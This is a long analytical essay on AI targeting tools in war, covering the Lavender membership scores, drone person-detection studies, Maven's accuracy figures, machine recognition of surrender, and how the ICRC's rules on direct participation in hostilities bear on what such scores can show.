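Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept some errors. B.'s comparison is reasonable, because grieving and exhausted analysts also make mistakes, and no one has published their error rate. But a faster method can harm more civilians even if it is more accurate, because it marks more people. If analysts choose 50 people by hand and are wrong about 20 per cent of them, they wrongly mark ten. If software chooses 37,000 people and is wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marks 3,700.

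In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) considers this increase in scale more dangerous than the machines' mistakes. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Many of the targets were buildings, so the total is not a count of people marked by Lavender.

### Who counts as a member

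The labels used to train Lavender may have been wrong. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained it, said its developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples of members included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza, so working for its government did not make someone a fighter.

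A system trained on data about rescue workers will give high scores to other people who communicate like them. Rescue workers may call one another at all hours and head towards explosions, as fighters also do. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag all kinds of civil defence staff and police officers.

Loose labels can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose that analysts check 100 marked people and conclude that 90 are affiliated with Hamas, including 15 police officers and rescue workers. The system appears to be 90 per cent accurate, although only 75 of the 100 are fighters. The article describes the result of the army's check as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but does not explain what the analysts counted as affiliation.

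Membership in an armed group may have no exact boundary. One source asked whether an operative includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong but has left. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the labels used to train Lavender followed similarly broad definitions, its scores would too. A more accurate score would still not establish whether membership makes someone a lawful target.

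### Relatives, neighbours and shared phones

Vasja Badalic, a criminologist quoted in The Spokesman-Review, warns that these scoring systems can mistake fighters' relatives, or people who work on propaganda or finance, for combatants because their communication patterns are similar. A fighter's brother, for example, may live in the same house, belong to the same family chat group and call the same cousins.

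The brother's features can look like several pieces of evidence when they are really only one. Suppose that 3 per cent of adults are members, and that each of these three features is five times as common among members as among non-members. If the features were independent, a man with all three would have a 79 per cent chance of being a member:

3/97 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3.87, and 3.87 ÷ (1 + 3.87) = 0.79

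But if all three follow from having a fighter in the family, they should count only once, and his chance is 13 per cent:

3/97 × 5 = 0.155, and 0.155 ÷ (1 + 0.155) = 0.13

A well-designed system can learn to discount repeated evidence if its data include enough militants' brothers who do not fight. It is unknown how well Lavender does this, but the officers said it wrongly marked some relatives of militants.

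An overall error rate can hide how much more often the system wrongly marks such people than other civilians. Suppose that, in the territory with 30,000 members, 150,000 civilians are close relatives of a member. If the system marks 5 per cent of these relatives and 0.3 per cent of other civilians, it marks about 1 per cent of civilians overall. Relatives make up three quarters of the civilians it wrongly marks, and their risk of being marked is about 17 times that of other civilians.

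Some mistakes come from assigning the evidence to the wrong person. Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most of its mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The 20-second check might catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son, because the son's voice would also be male.

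It is unclear whether the 10 per cent error rate includes these cases. If staff checked only whether the person on file was a member, they would have counted the result as correct even if someone else was carrying the phone. Facial recognition could provide an independent check, but it can also mistake a civilian for a known person. The Lieber Institute notes that bad lighting, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza, make this more likely.

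### When war changes ordinary behaviour

In wartime, civilians may start to behave in ways that used to be typical of militants. People replace lost phones, and those who flee to relatives may move again when the fighting gets closer. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel cut the power lines to Gaza and its only power station ran out of fuel, so many people could not keep a phone charged. Some of the features in Sariel's book and some of the habits SKYNET searched for would fit large numbers of these civilians.

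Suppose that 3 per cent of the men in a population are members of an armed group. In peacetime, 40 per cent of members and 4 per cent of non-members change phones within six months, so a man who changes phones has a 24 per cent chance of being a member. During the war, 60 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members change phones, and that chance falls to less than 4 per cent. A system that learned from peacetime records will still calculate 24 per cent.

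A new phone alone would probably not put anyone on a target list, but a displaced man may also have a new address, new contacts and a phone that is off most of the day. A system could count each of these as a separate sign of membership, even though displacement caused them all.

Developers can retrain a system on wartime records, but they need recent examples of confirmed members, and the fighting makes members harder to identify. If staff instead use people the system has already marked as members, they will train the next version on the earlier version's mistakes.

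## Telling fighters, civilians and surrendering soldiers apart in images

The Lavender system reportedly scored people using records that Israel had already collected about them. A drone crew may have only a few seconds of video of a stranger, and software that helps the crew has to use the same video. The software first has to find a person, and may then look for an object or a posture, name an action and suggest a role. Each step adds an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the image.

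| Step | Typical output | What the software assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Person | People here look like the people in the training images |
| Object or posture | Rifle, raised arms | A long, thin shape near the hands is a weapon |
| Action | Aiming, digging | The movement means the same here as in the training videos |
| Role | Fighter | People who carry rifles or move this way belong to an armed group |

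Even if software detects rifles perfectly, how often it is right to assume that a man with a rifle is a fighter depends on the base rate, meaning the share of armed men in the area who are fighters. If 40 of the 240 men with rifles in a rural district are fighters and the rest are farmers, herders and guards, five in six of the men the software marks would not be fighters. In a trench held by enemy infantry, nearly all the men it marks would be fighters.

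### Finding people from the air

At the same zoom, a person twice as far away is half as tall in the image and takes up a quarter as many pixels. Zooming in can restore the pixels, but the image then covers less ground.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage was private, so none of the detectors could have learned from it. The main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of the objects, raises few false alarms and draws its boxes in the right places.

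Without extra training, every model scored at least 58 out of 100 at finding people who covered at least 96 by 96 pixels. Scores were much lower for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels filmed from the air, where no model scored above 10. Models also lost marks for drawing boxes badly around objects they had found, such as leaving out a tank's gun barrel, so a score of 10 does not mean that a model missed nine objects in ten.

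Liezenga and colleagues then trained the models further on VisDrone, a collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. By a more lenient measure, one model's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on images from the ground. They concluded that developers still need to train on military footage, which is scarce.

Sarmah and Ranjan (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, also trained a small detector on VisDrone. It achieved 57 per cent precision and 41 per cent recall on those images, but in their own test flights the same detector found nearly everyone from altitudes of 16 to 25 metres. A detection rate therefore means little unless the altitude is also given.

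Camouflage can defeat a detector even at close range. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested a drone with a colour camera and a small on-board computer at distances of 9 to 117 metres. For a motionless person in earth tones, coverage (presumably the share of the footage in which the detector found the person) was between 0 and 7.5 per cent. A second check by a computer on the ground raised recall by 8.8 percentage points, but it could only examine candidates the drone had already picked out. Other methods can do much better. The same paper describes an earlier search drone that combined images taken along a set path through forest and found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert.

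Soldiers have more reason to hide than the subjects of most tests. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Poor detection of camouflaged soldiers can also put civilians at risk. If an area contains 100 camouflaged soldiers and 100 civilians in ordinary clothes, and a detector finds 5 per cent of the soldiers and 80 per cent of the civilians, only 5 of the 85 people it shows the crew will be soldiers.

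Readers of results for darkness and bad weather need to check how the researchers made the images. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, report better detection with night vision and thermal imaging than with plain grey images. They made all three from the same ordinary photographs. For night vision they brightened the grey image and tinted it green, and for thermal imaging they replaced shades of grey with colours. A dark jacket therefore looks cold in their thermal images even if the wearer is warm. The scores show how the software copes with recoloured photographs, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform at night.

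### Weapons and actions

A detector may find a person in an image that has too little detail to show what they are holding. If someone 1.8 metres tall fills 30 pixels from head to foot, each pixel covers 6 centimetres. A 90-centimetre rifle held side-on would be about 15 pixels long, with a barrel thinner than one pixel, and a mop handle would look much the same. The software may still guess correctly from the person's pose or surroundings, but it would be relying on what people in such places usually carry.

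The categories a system is trained on also limit what it can identify. Shuvo and colleagues trained a system to recognise seven: artillery, missile, radar, rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. With no category for civilians, it can only label a person as a soldier or leave them unlabelled. The models in Liezenga's study had only "person" and "vehicle", and the researchers noted that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

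Recognising an action is even harder, because the software usually has to follow the same person through several frames. Most of the public data was recorded in favourable conditions. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists an altitude of only 2 to 8 metres for UAV-Human, a dataset that researchers use for action recognition. A system that can tell digging from sweeping at that height may not be able to from 100 metres.

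Vision-language models can describe a scene without a fixed list of categories, but they still need enough pixels. *TDBench* (2025) tested several on simulated vehicles seen from 5 to 150 metres up, and accuracy generally fell with altitude. Accuracy peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles and at 15 metres for lorries and buses, because a camera too close to a large vehicle captures only part of it. People would probably be at least as hard to recognise as bicycles.

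Even a clear view of an action may not show its purpose. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Americans watching by drone mistook an aid worker's water containers for explosives.

### Where Maven's 60 per cent comes from

The best-known accuracy figure for a military system of this kind is about 60 per cent, for Maven. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, and American forces now use it worldwide as a targeting platform. Two separate figures of about 60 per cent have been published for Maven, more than six years apart.

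Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported on a trial with a small drone in the Middle East. The software correctly identified objects, including people, cars and types of building, about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent just over a week into the trial, after several updates. Some of that gain may have come from adapting the software to one place. A Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK said a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so the team had to refine the algorithm during the first five days.

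The accuracy figures now quoted for Maven come from Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, which repeated them in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg must have published the report by 29 February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduced its opening. The tests took place even earlier, so they did not measure the version that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

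It is also unclear what Maven's 60 per cent accuracy figure measures. If it covers only objects the software detected, a man the software missed would not count as a mistake. The figure is also not broken down into separate rates for people and for tanks, which are larger and easier to recognise.

*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven. She says the first algorithms in Somalia examined each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off and analysts stopped using them. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, the software found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. A system that is less accurate than people on average can still make useful finds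 like this one, though Manson says Maven remained unreliable for years afterwards.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven was not adapted to snow or tanks, and American staff had companies retrain it overnight on new satellite images, according to the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Manson adds that attempts to put automatic target recognition on board American drones had not succeeded, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

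More recent figures measure speed. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). Its recognition has probably improved since the Bloomberg report, but there seems to be no newer public accuracy figure.

An operator would also need to know when to doubt an individual label. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting tool that was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 but reported 90 per cent confidence. A general said the tool had been trained on the wrong data. Ignoring labels below 90 per cent confidence would have given an operator little protection from its mistakes.

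### Why surrender is hard to recognise

A system that identifies soldiers perfectly could still kill soldiers who are surrendering. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that autonomous weapons will often have difficulty recognising surrender.

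Recognising surrender is partly a problem of perception. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify an enemy soldier as a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule might find soldiers, but a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands would still match it. To recognise that he was surrendering, the machine would have to detect that he had left cover, put down the weapon and changed his posture.

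Signs of surrender are also conventions that vary between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow writes that no widely agreed signal exists for air combat, but other writers say a pilot can surrender by waggling the wings. The two sides in a battle may likewise disagree about whether a signal means surrender.

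Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and to make this so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. People have much practice reading such intentions in one another, and Sparrow expected machines to need years or decades to come close.

Soldiers can also fake surrender, which is a war crime when they do it to kill or wound an enemy who trusted the signal. Suppose an armed drone meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom have raised their hands to surrender. Its software recognises raised hands 95 per cent of the time, and wrongly reports them for 2 per cent of soldiers who have not raised their hands. The drone would spare 19 of the 20 who are surrendering and attack one, and would also spare about 20 of the 980 who are still fighting.

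If 100 of those fighters learn to raise their hands until the drone leaves, the drone will spare 95 of them as well. Only about 14 per cent of the soldiers it spares will then be surrendering, although it recognises raised hands as well as before. Its designers could make it require stronger evidence of surrender, but then it would kill more of the 20 soldiers who are really surrendering.

Sparrow considers three standards for how well a machine would have to recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do in war, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths has reason to accept the lowest standard, since a machine that did better than real soldiers would save lives, but someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right to protection will probably want a higher one. Sparrow does not choose between them. Applying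 even the lowest standard would require data on how often soldiers miss or ignore a surrender, which would be very hard to collect.

### Weapons that may not need to recognise it

Sparrow thinks the most promising solution is to limit autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or may be easier to recognise. A weapon that attacks submerged submarines or aircraft in flight will seldom meet anyone who is surrendering, and a machine might learn the signals that tank crews and ships use to surrender. This limit would, however, exclude much of the fighting that armies want autonomous weapons for.

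The alternatives to having machines recognise signs of surrender have bigger weaknesses. Asking a human for permission before every attack would work only with a good radio link and enough time. A weapon that attacked only people who were firing would avoid most surrendering soldiers, but the enemy could escape attack by holding fire whenever it came near. Soldiers might carry electronic beacons that signal surrender, but Sparrow doubts that every infantry soldier would have one, let alone every insurgent. Anyone who lost their beacon could not surrender to the machine unless it also recognised the older signs.

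The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes. If the target ship's crew surrenders after launch, their deaths are a tragedy, but the person who fired did nothing wrong, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. The torpedo did not need to be able to detect surrender, because that person could check for it before firing.

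A weapon on a "long leash" might patrol a wide area for months and choose among ships that nobody had seen when it was launched. No person would have checked whether a particular crew had surrendered, and the machine could not do so reliably. Sparrow takes seriously the argument that this is acceptable if the chance of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough. But he says he remains conflicted, because it still seems wrong to launch a weapon that may strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

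### Does the attacker have to read minds?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics describe a harder task than the law requires. A soldier must clearly express an intention to surrender, and the attacker has no duty to discover a hidden one. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise a visible pattern such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and he notes that some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already.

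Wood is right that the attacker does not have to establish what a soldier privately wants. That removes part of Sparrow's problem, but the machine still has to detect the signal and recognise it as surrender. A white cloth that is obvious to an infantryman 20 metres away may be three pixels in a drone's video. The claim about the sentry guns is weak evidence because it does not include how often they recognised surrender, at what distance or in what weather.

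Wood argues more broadly that the law regulates how people use weapons, and that every weapon has limits. He imagines a drone that attacks an enemy headquarters and sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. The alternative is a bomb that would kill everyone in the building, including five to ten civilians. Wood argues that the attacker must then use the drone because it would do less harm. This comparison depends on knowing the drone's error rate in that kind of building, and on the bomb being the only realistic alternative. If soldiers could capture the headquarters or wait until the civilians had left, the drone might no longer be the better choice.

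Wood says that a pilot cannot be expected to notice a wounded man as readily as a soldier in the same trench can. But he denies that a machine's limits excuse mistakes, so an army would not gain an excuse by buying weapons with poor sensors. Those limits restrict where a commander may use the machine, so the commander needs to know how often it misses a surrender. There seems to be no published field test of any surrender detector.

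*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) proposes software that would recognise protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are out of the fight. Its worked example finds red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital. Surrender is probably harder to recognise, because the red cross has a standard shape and is meant to be recognised from a distance, while a frightened soldier may wave a shirt, kneel or lie down, possibly behind a tree.

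### Surrendering to a drone in Ukraine

Soldiers have already surrendered to uncrewed machines controlled by people. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an assault that used no Ukrainian infantry.

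Near Bakhmut, the crew had to work out what the soldier's gestures meant and decide whether to trust them. They also stopped attacking, found a way to answer him and led him to people who could take him prisoner. A surrender detector would help only with recognising the gestures. The soldier could change his signals when he thought the crew had not understood. Doing so would be less useful with a machine that recognised a fixed set of poses.

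An army's ability to collect prisoners can also affect whether it recognises surrender. Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrender to a machine may be entitled to rejoin the fight if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. An army that expected this might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

### Soldiers who give no signal

Under the same treaty, soldiers who are incapacitated or in the enemy's power are also hors de combat (out of the fight), even if they never signal surrender. Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that this status can depend on what each side can do to the other.

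Umbrello and Wood imagine tanks in a desert that meet enemy foot soldiers who have rifles but no radio and nothing that could damage a tank. The soldiers are healthy and have not surrendered, but they cannot threaten the tanks or anyone else. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews should treat them as out of the fight unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. If the tanks are escorting infantry, the soldiers could kill someone with their rifles, so they remain lawful targets.

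A drone could face the same problem if, on its way to another target, it passed over armed soldiers who could not shoot it down. By this argument it should leave them alone, but if it were protecting a team on the ground nearby, it could attack them. The video could be identical in both cases, so the software would also need information on where friendly troops and civilians were and what the soldiers' weapons could reach. Umbrello and Wood do not think such judgements are technically plausible for machines at present, and they conclude that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules as the situation changes.

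Many armies would reject the argument about the tanks, since they routinely try to attack enemies who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood admit they cannot directly answer a similar objection, that an army may lawfully bomb a train carrying tank crews far from the front. Wood has since moved away from part of the argument. In a note to his later article, he rejects the view that a defenceless enemy is automatically out of the fight, because a person who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to go on fighting.

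It is much less controversial that recognising the wounded depends on context. A soldier lying on the ground may be dead, unconscious, hiding or waiting to shoot, and one image may fit all four. If he keeps still in an earth-coloured uniform, a colour detector will probably not find him. If he crawls towards help, the software is more likely to find him, but his movement may also suggest that he can still fight.

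## Whether a score can answer the legal questions about a person

An attacker who knows that a man is carrying a rifle, or that his phone records resemble a fighter's, still does not know whether it is lawful to attack him. Uniformed soldiers are the simplest case. The law allows the enemy to attack them even when they are asleep, with a few exceptions, such as medics and soldiers who have surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Anyone else is a civilian or a member of an armed group, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

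The treaties do not define what it means to take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC proposed a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), after several years of meetings with legal and military experts. The guidance does not bind states, and some reject parts of it, but most discussions of the subject start from it.

### The three elements of direct participation

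An act has to meet three conditions at once. One is that it must be likely to cause enough harm, whether by damaging the other side's military operations or capacity, or by killing or injuring people the law protects, or destroying objects it protects. The harm need not happen, so a failed ambush can still count.

The act must also cause the harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in one causal step. Planting a roadside bomb is direct, but buying the parts or assembling the bomb in a workshop is not. The experts were divided about bomb-makers. An act that does no harm alone can still count if it is an integral part of a specific operation. For example, one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without him.

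Finally, the act must be designed to help one side in the conflict by harming the other, which the ICRC calls belligerent nexus. A man who shoots at soldiers to stop them murdering his family harms an army, but his purpose is not to help its enemy. The same goes for a thief who steals military equipment for his own use.

A civilian who meets all three conditions regains protection when the act ends, and can lose it again by taking part again.

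### A driver and his passenger

A drone is following a car with two men in it. Software has given the passenger a high score for membership of an armed group, and nobody knows anything about the driver. Under the ICRC's guidance, the driver's legal position depends on facts that the video may not show.

| What is happening | Is the driver taking a direct part? |
|---|---|
| The passenger is a fighter going home to his family | No, because the trip is not part of an attack |
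| The passenger is a recruit going to general training | No, because this only builds up the group's capacity |
| The driver is knowingly taking the passenger to an ambush | Almost certainly, from the time they set out |
| The passenger is going to an ambush and the driver has no idea | Probably not |
| The passenger has threatened the driver into taking him to an ambush | Possibly, because being under pressure does not generally preserve protection |
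| They are driving away from the ambush | Yes, until they have left the operation, for instance by hiding their weapons and doing something else |

The fourth answer extends the ICRC's example of a driver who does not know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. The driver keeps his protection because he is not doing anything hostile in a meaningful sense. The ICRC treats such cases as exceptional. It would normally have the attacker ask whether the act, in its circumstances, can reasonably be seen as designed to help one side, without needing to know the driver's private motives.

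The passenger needs a separate assessment. If he has a lasting combat role in the group, he is a lawful target even on the way home, but the attacker must count the driver's likely death as civilian harm and call off the strike if the expected harm is excessive. Similarly, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. If he drives it from a factory to a port, the truck is a lawful target but he is not.

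A score for the passenger therefore provides very little information about the driver. Take an invented case in which the score means an 80 per cent chance that the passenger belongs to the group. If 70 per cent of such members have a combat role, the chance that he is a fighter is 56 per cent. If one in ten of the fighters' car journeys is part of an attack, and half of the drivers on those journeys know it, the chance that this driver is knowingly taking a fighter to an attack is under 3 per cent:

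0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.028

Other data could raise that figure a great deal, such as evidence that the car had stopped at a weapons store or that the driver had helped to load a mortar. That evidence is about this particular journey, whereas the passenger's score would be the same on every journey he took.

### Whether membership is enough

The ICRC counts only the fighting wing of a movement as an organised armed group, not its political or humanitarian branches. People belong to the group if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this function before his first attack, and a former fighter loses it once he has returned to civilian life. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight, although their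 own state may prosecute them.

This category is meant to stop people from being "farmers by day and fighters by night". If people who fight regularly regained protection after every attack, they would have a large advantage over soldiers, whom the enemy may attack at any time.

The United States uses a broader test. Its Law of War Manual allows attacks on people who are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, even if they have no combat role. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches. The best argument for the American one is equality. Under the ICRC's test, an army's cook is a lawful target, but a cook who works full-time for an armed group is not. The ICRC defends this difference on practical grounds. Armies formally enlist people and put them in uniform, but armed groups rarely do either, and their members may have joined by choice,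 under compulsion or through their clan. Without the combat-role requirement, an attacker has to rely on signs such as family ties and general affiliation, which the ICRC rejects as prone to error and abuse.

This dispute affects what a membership score means. Under the American test, a well-made score comes closer to answering the legal question if its training examples fit the legal definition. Lavender's training examples reportedly included civil defence workers, whose membership would be doubtful under either test. Under the ICRC's test, the examples would have to be people with a known combat role, and the features would have to distinguish fighters from the recruiters and cousins who talk to them every day. The ICRC accepts repeated participation in attacks as evidence of a combat role if the circumstances show that the role is lasting, but frequent calls to fighters are much weaker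 evidence.

The score also has to be current. According to the ICRC, even if a civilian who belongs to no armed group has repeatedly taken part in hostilities, that person's future conduct cannot be reliably predicted. A man who helped with an ambush in March may be a protected civilian in April, while a database still lists him as a participant.

### Why hostile intent is a different test

Soldiers often speak of "hostile intent", which sounds like the third element of direct participation but comes from rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes these rules as official directives on when, where, how and against whom the military may use force. They must comply with the laws of war. In American rules, hostile intent means a threat of imminent force against US forces or others they are protecting. It allows a soldier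 to act in self-defence before the other person fires.

A person can meet the test for hostile intent or the test for direct participation without meeting the other. A bank robber who aims at a passing patrol in order to escape shows hostile intent but is not taking part in the war. A civilian lookout for an ambush is taking part, yet a government may, for political reasons, order its troops not to shoot lookouts. The experts the ICRC consulted thought it unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous to define direct participation by hostile intent.

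The driver might also be racing towards a checkpoint because his passenger is bleeding to death. He is not participating in hostilities, but the soldiers have a few seconds to decide whether he is about to ram them. Software that measures his speed and direction could help them decide. It would help less with a decision to bomb his house the following night, when he would be threatening nobody. A membership score may be evidence of a man's role, but not of whether he is about to attack.

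The word "hostile" on a screen could refer to either test or to neither. The fighter-aircraft software described earlier applies it to certain combinations of type, distance and direction. An operator who reads the label as a finding of hostile intent is adding a legal conclusion to the software's output.

### What a machine reading can contribute

| Legal question | What the attacker has to judge | What software may supply |
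|---|---|---|
| Membership, under the ICRC's test | Whether the person has a lasting combat role | Resemblance to people on a list |
| Harm | What this act is likely to do | A label such as "rifle" or "digging" |
| Direct causation | Whether the act is part of a specific attack | Routes, timing and contacts |
| Belligerent nexus | Whether the act is designed to help one side | Usually only indirect clues |
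| Hostile intent | Whether force is imminent | Speed, direction, a raised weapon |

Some of the evidence in the third column may be better than anything a person could gather unaided, but it answers narrower questions than those in the second column. The ICRC gives the example of a crowd blocking a road that an army needs. Refugees blocking the road are not participating in hostilities, however much they delay the army, but people blocking it to help insurgents escape may be. A perfect count of the people and vehicles would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out why the crowd is there.

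More data could reduce this gap. Software that combined the video with intercepted calls might find a call in which an insurgent commander asked the crowd to stay. The attacker would then have good evidence of the roadblock's purpose, but still couldn't answer the legal questions about a family at the back who had come along with their luggage.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law notes. The ICRC applies the same presumption when there is doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities or whether someone has joined an armed group.

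Some doubt nearly always remains, and the ICRC asks for the level of certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, rather than the certainty of a criminal trial. Those circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. If a suspected fighter is asleep at home and staff could watch the house for another day, they have little excuse for acting on a weak identification. But soldiers with five seconds before a car reaches them cannot investigate further.

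An attacker must also take all feasible precautions to verify the target. Before an officer decides whether a score of 80 is enough, they must therefore ask what else they have time to check. A phone call to a colleague might reveal that the passenger is a dentist, and the score cannot show whether anyone has made that call.

The United States long resisted the presumption that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the 2015 US manual denied that customary law, which binds states through their general practice, contained such a presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon changed the manual to require commanders to apply it. It added that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments of what they knew.

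Some military lawyers disliked the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger both groups. A former adviser to commanders, writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, objects that a lawyer would have to tell a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. This is a fair complaint, and the ICRC's list of circumstances does not fully answer it, because the list gives the lawyer factors to consider without specifying how much certainty is enough.

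A fixed percentage would create other problems. A rule requiring 90 per cent certainty might get soldiers killed at the checkpoint, yet be too lax for the sleeping man, whom the army could keep watching. Errors would also accumulate over a campaign. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes, each on one person with exactly 90 per cent certainty, it should expect 100 of those people to be unlawful targets. Governments would probably be reluctant to sign a treaty that included the 90 per cent figure. They would also have to agree on what the percentage measured and how to check that the software was calibrated.

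Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that much of the law depends on what a "reasonable commander" would do, but that programmers have to turn such judgements into numbers. Vestner expects AI to make parts of the law more objective. This could help, because a written number is easier to inspect than a commander's intuition. But the number may come from an engineer or from a targeting cell that needs more targets, and an army could come to use it as its standard for how much doubt is acceptable without any state having agreed to it.

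### Tools, a moratorium and the idealised human

The ICRC wants people to make the legal determination but accepts that they may use software to help. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law imposes duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The ICRC also thinks that well-designed tools could reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protected emblems. Some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties.

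This position rests on the duty to consider all the information reasonably available. A person who approves an attack based only on the software's output is a "rubber stamp", even if the output is correct. Software has only the data it receives, whereas an officer may know that a village held a wedding yesterday, which would explain a convoy. The weakness of the position is that it leaves open how much time or access to the underlying evidence an officer needs to be more than a rubber stamp.

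Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of rights, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and make the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

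Its main legal argument is that attackers must be able to foresee how their methods will perform in order to obey the rules on distinction and precautions, but armies are fielding these systems before anyone has tested them properly. An officer who cannot examine an inference is applying the law to a picture of the situation that may be wrong in ways the screen does not show. Withdrawing a faulty system later does not help the people it has already misidentified. Human Rights Watch adds that an army which chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks.

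That last point is persuasive even to someone who rejects the moratorium. The case for a complete halt is harder to assess, because armies would still choose targets, using analysts whose own error rate in judging people is unknown. It is also unclear when an output becomes the "basis" of a decision. A membership score that places a man on a target list surely qualifies, but a machine translation of one intercepted call may or may not.

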